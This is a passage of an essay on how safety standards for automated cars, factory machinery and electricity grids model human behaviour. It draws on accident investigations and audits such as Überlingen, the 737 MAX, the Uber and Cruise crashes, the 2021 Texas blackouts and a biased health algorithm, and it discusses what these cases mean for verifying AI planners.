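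The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* notes that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It covers how fast a pedestrian might step out, but not what happens if the software mistakes her for something else, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### A careful driver as the benchmark

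UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. In the 2021 text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the minimum gap at 60 kilometres an hour is 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds. With the response time, acceleration and braking from the RSS example, that gap is enough only if the car ahead brakes at no more than about 6.6 metres per second squared. If the following car reacted faster or braked harder, it could cope with a harder stop. Any fixed gap depends on an assumption about how hard the car ahead will brake, even if the table lists only metres and seconds.

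The regulation's "competent and careful human driver" is a benchmark for the automated car. If this driver, put in the car's place in a simulated emergency, could have avoided the crash, the car should avoid it too. The driver model is therefore part of the safety specification, not the behaviour set. Assuming slow reactions is cautious when a verifier bounds what other drivers might do, but in a benchmark it makes the test easier to pass.

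The regulation gives two mathematical models of this driver. In the first, the driver notices another car cutting in once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. She takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and she brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The regulation gives no source for these numbers, although a Japanese carmakers' association has published some background. The second model uses fuzzy logic to predict where both cars are going, and the driver brakes in proportion to the danger.

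Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in front of an American volunteer. They deleted the volunteer's braking from each recording and let each model brake instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

The driver model with fixed reaction times did worse than the volunteers. It braked in 34 of the 38 events, a median of half a second later than the real driver, and was later in 27 of them. It crashed three times. In all three crashes the other car moved across quickly, but the model's reaction delay stayed the same. The fuzzy driver model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 events and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

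If the benchmark driver reacts too slowly, regulators may approve an automated car that crashes where people would not. If it is too cautious, they may call a crash preventable when no human could have prevented it, because the benchmark driver would already have slowed down for a slight movement that a real driver would ignore.

The sample is small and contains only drivers who avoided a crash, usually by braking hard. Two thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were, if anything, less careful than average, which makes the slow model look worse. They also found no earlier test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so the numbers seem to have been written into the regulation without such a test.

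In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, so someone will again have to define a competent human driver. The rules also require manufacturers to record safety data and monitor performance on the road, which could provide better evidence for that definition.

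### What crash records can test

The largest published record comes from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than Waymo estimates for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The reduction varies widely by type of crash.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
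|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the expected total but almost half of Waymo's. This could be because an automated car can keep its distance from the car ahead but cannot stop others from running into it. It could also be because the car brakes when the driver behind does not expect it. The published figures count crashes regardless of fault and do not show which car hit the other, so they are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

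These figures are good evidence about the system as a whole, including its assumptions about people. Real drivers have been reacting to these cars for years, and any bullying has not cancelled the gain. Waymo reports on its own cars, and its benchmark for injuries includes an estimate of crashes that people never report to the police. But it publishes the underlying data, and an 82 per cent reduction is too large for plausible errors of this kind to explain.

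The figures do not test any single assumption. A car that usually keeps twice the required gap could have an excellent record even if drivers ahead sometimes braked harder than it assumed they could. To test that assumption, engineers would have to count every time this happened, including the many times nobody was hurt.

Crash records are also of limited use for rare harms. Waymo has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and its comparison leaves out freeways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one death per billion hours of driving, and calculate that demonstrating it would take about 30 billion miles. That is about 110 times Waymo's total, and they argue that the mileage count would have to restart whenever the software changed.

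### Walking and reaching speeds in factories

In factories, the human-behaviour model can be a single speed. A light curtain is a row of beams in front of a machine, which stops when a hand or a body breaks one of them. The curtain has to be far enough away that the machine stops before the person gets there. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition of the standard:

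*S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*.

Here *S* is the distance, *K* the speed of approach and *T* the time until the machine is safe. *D* is how far someone can reach past the curtain before it reacts, and *Z* is a supplement for other factors. The standard sets *K* at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for reaching.

If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the reaching speed gives a distance of 600 millimetres, ignoring *D* and *Z*. Because this is above 500, the standard lets the engineer use the walking speed instead, which gives 480, but she must round that up to 500. A hand that kept moving at 2 metres per second would cover 500 millimetres in 0.25 seconds, before the press had stopped. The standard presumably allows this because reaching that far usually means moving the whole body, which is slower.

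ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". Long use is some evidence for them, because a speed that was badly wrong for ordinary movements would probably have caused many injuries. But the standard excludes people who run, jump or fall, and it covers only those aged 14 and over. If a machine takes half a second to stop, the standard's walking speed gives a safety distance of 0.8 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cross that distance in 0.27 seconds, before the machine stopped.

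Employers can do a lot to make these exclusions true, such as keeping children out, clearing the floor and training staff not to run. But a hospital or care home cannot exclude falls, which are among the most foreseeable events for its patients, so a number that is well supported in a factory can be unsound there.

The distance a moving robot must keep from people changes as it moves. In what ISO calls "speed and separation monitoring", the robot slows down or changes course to stay far enough from the person its sensors detect. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake, travelling 0.2 metres as it brakes. In that time the person walks 0.8 metres and the robot travels 0.3 metres in total, so it must begin reacting when they are 1.1 metres apart, plus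 an allowance for sensor errors. If the robot moves at a quarter of that speed and brakes equally hard, 0.36 metres plus the allowance is enough.

The 2024 edition adds a calculation for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown. The machine then has to keep its distance from people on every side. In a crowd of 0.55 people per square metre, an average of two people would be within 1.1 metres of it, so it could move only very slowly. On a factory floor with few people, it could usually travel at full speed.

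Instruments can at least record walking speed, as they can pilot response time (five seconds in the collision-avoidance proofs). A factory whose sensors already track people could check how often someone exceeds 1.6 metres per second, without waiting for an accident.

### Forecasting what millions of people will switch on

Power companies model far more people at once, without representing anyone individually. A demand forecast predicts total consumption from the weather, the hour, the day of the week and past use. If a million homes each have a main fuse that allows 14 kilowatts, they could draw 14 gigawatts in total. Planners might expect only 2 kilowatts per home at the peak, or 2 gigawatts in total, assuming that people will never all switch everything on at once.

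Meter readings test this assumption every day, so it rests on much more data than the speeds and braking rates do. But those data come mostly from ordinary days, and the forecast matters most on the coldest evening in decades, when millions of households turn up the heating at once, as they did in Texas in February 2021.

Planners therefore keep a reserve margin, which is generating capacity beyond the forecast peak, to cover forecast errors and power station breakdowns. Suppose the forecast peak is 2 gigawatts and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 megawatts. If nothing breaks down, a reserve of 160 megawatts is enough for about 98 per cent of peaks, and 240 megawatts is enough for about 99.9 per cent. Neither reserve is a worst-case bound, and if extreme weather makes large errors more common than the bell curve implies, both percentages are too high.

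The right size of the reserve depends on how much harm a power cut does, so the price planners put on that harm determines how much of people's possible behaviour they prepare for. Suppose one more megawatt of standby capacity costs £70,000 a year, and customers lose £23,271 for each megawatt-hour they go without. The extra megawatt is worth buying only if customers would otherwise go without it for more than three hours a year. Britain's long-standing reliability target is also an expected shortfall of about three hours a year, though operators can try other emergency measures before they cut anyone off.

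### One price for losing power

A current British estimate of the "value of lost load" is £23,271 per megawatt-hour. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* derived this figure from a stated-preference survey, which asked customers what they would choose in imagined power cuts. The survey was done for the Energy Networks Association, which published the study. Another consultancy, London Economics, found a similar value in 2013, equal to £23,575 in 2025 prices. People now ask for less compensation for a short power cut, but they also use less electricity, and the two changes almost cancel out.

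At this price, an hour without power costs a home that would have used half a kilowatt-hour about £12, whoever lives there. Electricity North West's *VoLL 2 Customer Survey (Multiplier Effect) Key Findings Report* (2020) points out that a uniform value assumes a power cut affects all customers equally.

The estimated value of avoiding a power cut can depend more on the question asked than on which customers answer it. Electricity North West, a regional network operator, surveyed about 5,000 households and 1,000 small and medium-sized businesses across Britain. It left out large industrial customers because they can do more to protect their own supply. According to its *VoLL summary factsheet*, households would pay £2,000 per megawatt-hour to avoid a cut but would want £17,500 to accept one. The businesses would pay £17,500 and would want £47,500.

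Households' answers differ by a factor of almost nine depending on whether they are asked what they would pay to avoid a power cut or what they would accept as compensation for one. What people would pay depends on how much money they have, so a power cut appears to cost a poor household less. Asking what they would accept assumes they are already entitled to the supply. Choosing between the two questions is another form of the dispute about baselines for harm, and a larger survey would not settle it.

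Dividing the value of avoiding a power cut by the energy lost can also mislead. NERA found that customers mind a power cut more in winter than in summer, but the winter value per megawatt-hour is lower because they use more electricity then. Suppose a household would want £15 in compensation for an hour's cut in winter, when it normally uses 0.75 kilowatt-hours in that time, and £12 in summer, when it uses 0.5. The value per megawatt-hour is £20,000 in winter and £24,000 in summer.

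The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) publishes separate values for different kinds of households and businesses in *Values of customer reliability* (2024). CaPPRe and Synergies Economic Consulting (2024) carried out the surveys, which asked people how much they would pay and had them choose between hypothetical levels of service. AER limits the values to unplanned power cuts of up to 12 hours. For Texas, Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) reports a single system-wide value of $35,685 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour power cut.

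These surveys capture few of the harms that long blackouts cause. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the value of lost load and adds ten further costs to households, because the usual figure omits some harms that appear only when the power stays off. Field data can also show that an estimate is too high. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026), in *Zero Energy Day*, found that a nationwide blackout in Chile cut economic activity by 35 per cent that day, but that extra activity on the following days made up half of the loss. Their data measure the transactions that businesses and customers lost, but don't record who was frightened or ill.

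Britain protects its most vulnerable electricity customers mainly through measures other than the value of lost load. Households that depend on medical equipment can join a Priority Services Register, which gives them advance notice of planned power cuts and extra help in unplanned ones, but does not guarantee their supply. In a national shortage, the emergency rules exempt critical sites, such as some major hospitals, from planned cuts. Operators disconnect whole areas at a time, so a home with a dialysis machine usually loses power with the rest of its street. A verifier that used only the value of lost load would miss even these limited protections. It would need a separate limit for each of these customers.

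### Who decides what to leave out

Millions of people drive, work beside machines and use electricity within limits like these, which is strong evidence against the claim that any model of people must be either false or useless. The limits cover most of what people do but are narrow enough to allow useful plans.

The safety record of these standards may not carry over fully to AI planners. Human designers often leave more room than a standard requires, and some of the record may be due to that habit. An AI system that lays out a factory to save floor space would put every light curtain at exactly the minimum distance. Workers who move slightly faster than the standard assumes would then lose whatever protection the extra room had given them.

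A standard can also be widely used without its limits covering everything people do. Drivers sometimes brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, workers run, and households all turn up the heating on the same night. The people who set the limits knew this and decided that covering these acts would take up too much road, floor space or generating capacity. For machinery, ISO invited trade unions and organisations for people with special needs to help draft the standard, along with manufacturers and employers. An AI developer who uses that standard's walking speed is also accepting the drafters' decision not to cover a worker who trips.

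## Accident investigations and audits: behaviour and harm outside the model

When a worker trips, or a pilot does something the designers had ruled out, investigators reconstruct what everyone had assumed. Their reports compare those assumptions with what people did, sometimes second by second. The reports are poor evidence of how often assumptions fail, because investigators don't examine flights on which crews reacted as expected.

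The six cases below show which false assumptions experienced engineers and regulators accepted. None of the systems came with a guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose, so the cases are not evidence that such a guarantee would fail or that it would have saved anyone. For each case, we can ask whether a larger behaviour set or a richer specification would have exposed the mistake, but this is much easier to answer once the missing behaviour is known.

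### Two orders for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. About 35 seconds before they collided, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issued instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Only the Boeing's crew followed them, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later confirmed that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed the instructions.

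*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev to descend seven seconds before its TCAS sounded "climb, climb". The crew had just pushed the nose down when they heard it. The copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. TCAS did not transmit its advice to the ground, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report that they were descending.

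TCAS depended on each crew starting to follow its advice within five seconds, whatever anyone else told them. The crews' rules did not clearly require this. The Tupolev's operations manual described lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and international rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. The BFU listed these contradictory rules among the causes, along with the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to keep descending.

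An auditor could therefore have found the missing behaviour by reading a manual, without any theory of how pilots think. A proof covering a crew that obeys the controller would have failed for the TCAS of that time. The system could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that no reversal came if one crew ignored the advice and both aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude.

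The control room had also departed from its written plan. The roster provided two controllers, but for years managers had tolerated one of them resting through the quiet hours. A world model based on the roster would have assumed that both were working during those hours, when usually only one was. On the night of the collision, technicians had also disabled the direct telephone lines and the visual conflict warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

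### Allowing for pilots who disobey

The BFU asked the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, to make pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, in an attempt to make the old assumption true. Engineers also changed TCAS to handle a wider range of behaviour. Version 7.1 acts as a runtime monitor for human behaviour, checking whether crews are complying and reversing the advice if necessary when one is not, according to NBAA (2012), the American business aviation association. An earlier form of this change existed before the accident, and Eurocontrol's simulation indicated that it would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed advice.

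The change had a drawback, which Chludzinski (2009) measured in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* using about 8.4 million simulated encounters. The table compares version 7.1 with its predecessor. In the table, a near-collision means the aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically at their closest point.

| Encounter | Near-collisions removed | Near-collisions added |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot ignores the advice | 648 | 40 |
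| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

Protecting a pilot from another who disobeys the system's advice made the system slightly worse when both pilots obey. In most of the 23 new cases, an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet a minute took so long to change direction that the software wrongly classified the delay as a chase and reversed its advice unnecessarily. Chludzinski considered these cases undesirable but not alarming, because they combined rare speeds with rare equipment.

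The simulations deliberately used difficult encounters, so the counts are not accident rates. But if the first and last rows covered equal numbers of encounters, version 7.1 would prevent more near-collisions than it caused whenever a pilot ignored the advice in more than about 4 per cent of encounters between equipped aircraft.

Radar data suggest that pilots fail to comply far more often than that. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, covers nine million flight hours and classifies only 38 per cent of TCAS instructions as followed. Pilots ignored or flew against 58 per cent. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots were still not following almost a third correctly. FlightGlobal notes Eurocontrol's caution that the study could not directly establish whether safety had suffered. Still, the study provides rates, which no accident report can,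 and these rates are a problem for any proof that assumes pilots respond correctly within five seconds, as the proofs about TCAS's successor do.

### Pilots tested without the alarms

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It could act on the reading from a single sensor. If a pilot corrected the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS soon after take-off on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

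The US accident investigator examined what Boeing had expected of the pilots in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. Four assumptions mattered:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls.
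- Trained crews would carry out the memorised procedure for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they agreed with guidance from the US regulator, the FAA. Boeing had also tested pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the tail's stabiliser directly and did not simulate the broken sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots in the test therefore faced none of the warnings that the sensor fault also set off on the real flights, where the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

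The crews responded in different ways. On the first flight that crashed, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. On the second, the crew apparently used the right switches to cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. Shortly before impact, the recorder showed electric trim movements consistent with the switches being back on. A different crew had met the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight. They cut off the trim, switched it back on, cut it off again when the problem returned, and landed safely.

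One of the three crews succeeded, but that does not establish a success rate. Investigators looked at the successful flight only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight, and crews elsewhere may have handled similar faults without anyone investigating. The NTSB also stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. It concluded that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

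In a formal model, this mistake means using the wrong conditional probability. Suppose 999 crews in 1,000 respond correctly when only the stabiliser moves, but only 900 do when several alarms also go off. If the sensor fault always produces the alarms, the chance of a wrong response is 10 per cent, a hundred times the 0.1 per cent found in the test without the alarms.

A behaviour set could have exposed the danger without these percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each MCAS action moves the stabiliser ten steps nose-down and that the pilot loses control at 25 steps. If she undoes seven steps each time, three remain after every cycle, and the sixth action brings the total to 25. At about 20 seconds a cycle, this takes less than two minutes. A model checker that let the pilot undo any amount of each movement, from none to all, would find this sequence and a shorter one in which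 she does nothing.

No airliner could pass verification if the modelled pilot never acted, but the search would show where safety depends on the pilot responding quickly and completely. Boeing's redesign of MCAS removed much of this dependence. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilot able to control the aircraft with the column alone.

One of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA was to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

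### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the official findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Because she was not in a crosswalk, the software did not predict that she would cross, according to Smart Cities Dive.

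The software had enough time to stop the car. At the road's limit of 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop in about 29 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when a car at that speed would have been 24 metres away.

Streetsblog USA reports that people had crossed on foot at that spot before, and the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away. Any list of reasonably foreseeable behaviour should have included crossing there. At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would have covered about 8 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, so she was probably already in the road when the car detected her. It would have been enough to assume that a person in the road may keep walking, without also assuming that anyone on any pavement might step out at any moment, which would have forced the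 car to crawl.

That rule protects a person only if the car classifies them as one. Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg, and its prediction changed with each new label. A sound model would assume that an unidentified object can do anything that any of its possible labels permits, such as continuing along the lane like a vehicle or crossing it like a pedestrian. The car would then have to avoid a larger area, and with poor sensors it would often brake unnecessarily.

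Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). That would have been early enough to avoid the collision. But Uber knew about this crash when it revised the software, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to the next unexpected pedestrian.

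The test car's backup was also a person, its operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it hit the pedestrian. Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and it had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was in control. The NTSB also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised operators.

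Any realistic behaviour set should include an operator who looks away for six seconds, especially when her task is to watch a machine that seldom needs intervention. An engineer who included that behaviour would have seen that one missed pedestrian and one glance at a phone were together enough to kill someone. The NTSB asked the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) responded the following March. A required self-assessment could at least make a developer write down what it expects of the operator.

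### A backup manoeuvre that dragged a woman

A correct account of how people behave may not be enough to keep them safe after a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

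IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision. The engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi then failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Modelling a larger set of pedestrian movements would not have corrected any of these errors, since she could no longer move.

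The taxi's software was sensibly designed to get out of traffic after a minor collision. But it put a crash that left a woman under the car in the same category as a side impact that scratches a door. The specification needed a rule against moving while someone might be trapped, and the model needed a variable for whether anyone was trapped. That variable, which concerned the person in most danger, is an omitted variable in the sense of the theory above.

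Suppose somebody is under or against the car in one of every 500 crashes that the sensors report as side impacts. Pulling over after such a report would then have a 0.2 per cent chance of moving the car while someone is in its way, which is 2,000 times a limit of one in a million. If the rule were added, the car would have to stay where it was unless a sensor underneath or a person on the scene could confirm that nobody was there. A stationary car can block ambulances and cause further crashes, so the specification would also have to limit those risks.

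Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to the recall notice quoted by NHTSA, the cars might pull over when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. The case matters for guaranteed-safe AI because a backup controller often takes over just after the main system has made an error about its surroundings. If the backup relies on the same wrong information, it may repeat the error. The backup's own safety proof should therefore cover situations in which the sensors are wrong, including those in which the system has already hurt somebody.

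The technical account comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024) based a safety analysis on it and describes a 109-page legal report, mostly about who knew and said what, and an 86-page technical report with redactions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, the state said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Cruise acknowledges this in its statement. Regulators who rely on a developer to report departures from the model are also making an assumption about how people will behave.

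### Cutting off the fuel for the power stations

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas just as people needed heating. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability, investigated jointly. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the year's highest winter demand. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to stop the grid collapsing.

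Some of those cuts hit the facilities that supplied gas to the power stations. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not designated as critical customers or otherwise protected from the cuts. In effect, ERCOT's plan treated these sites as ordinary consumers. ERCOT had not anticipated the problem, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* from MMUA, an association of Minnesota utilities.

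A simple calculation shows the effect this omission can have. Suppose that every 1,000 megawatts of cuts also stop enough gas production to remove 200 megawatts of generation. Closing a gap of 10,000 megawatts then takes 12,500 megawatts of cuts, because the lost generation offsets a fifth of each cut. If it offsets a fraction *f*, the operator must cut 10,000/(1 − *f*) megawatts. The total is 20,000 megawatts when *f* is a half and grows without limit as *f* approaches one, at which point no amount of cutting is enough.

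Nobody knows the real fraction, partly because many of the critical gas sites had never been identified. The loop was not the main cause of the disaster, which began with frozen equipment. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems had already failed or reduced output by 14 February, the day before ERCOT ordered the cuts. A richer world model would have exposed the loop, but the power stations would still have frozen.

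A wider range of weather and demand scenarios would have exposed more of the danger, but planners had already imagined severe cold and accepted too little protection against it. This was the fourth time in ten years that cold-weather breakdowns had threatened the reliability of the American grid, after 2011, 2014 and 2018 (Utility Dive, 2021).

The grid survived, so the cuts achieved their immediate purpose. But about 4.5 million Texans lost power and more than 200 people died because of the storm, according to Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. The state's health department eventually counted 246 deaths, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 based on excess mortality. Official counts include only deaths that someone linked to the storm. Excess mortality also captures deaths that nobody linked, but it has a wide margin of error. A specification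 that limits deaths therefore has to define how to count them.

A target in megawatts doesn't represent any of these people. If there had been a limit on each household's hours without heating, a verifier could have rejected a plan that left the same homes cold for days while others kept their power, provided the operator had the switches to share the cuts more evenly.

The inquiry made 28 recommendations. FERC called for stronger mandatory standards for cold weather and much better coordination between gas and electricity companies. In 2021, Texas passed a law requiring officials to designate critical gas facilities. A list of these facilities corrects the known omission, but it will stay accurate only if companies report new sites and changes to old ones.

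### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The Texas deaths were visible within days, but an algorithm can cause harm for years without any event that would prompt an investigation. Someone then has to look for the harm. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. Tools of this kind assess more than 200 million people in the United States, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

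The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because access to care was unequal. Suppose two patients have the same illness. One sees several specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. If the threshold for extra help is $8,000, a program that predicts costs perfectly selects only the first.

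At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 more Black patients would get help. These patients missed care they needed, and they may not have known that an algorithm had ranked them.

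The auditors found the bias by comparing the scores with an outcome the program did not predict, signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records. A larger behaviour set would not have revealed the bias, because no patient did anything unexpected. A runtime monitor that only compared predicted with actual costs would also have missed it, since those could agree perfectly. The auditors examined everyone with a score, whereas an accident investigation examines only cases in which something has gone wrong, so they could measure how large the problem was in this program.

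A richer specification could have required equally ill patients to have the same chance of help whatever their race. To check that, the verifier would need both illness and race in the world model, even if the program never used race. Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. But medical records are an imperfect measure of illness. Someone who cannot get an appointment has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs, so a program trained on those records may classify her as healthy.
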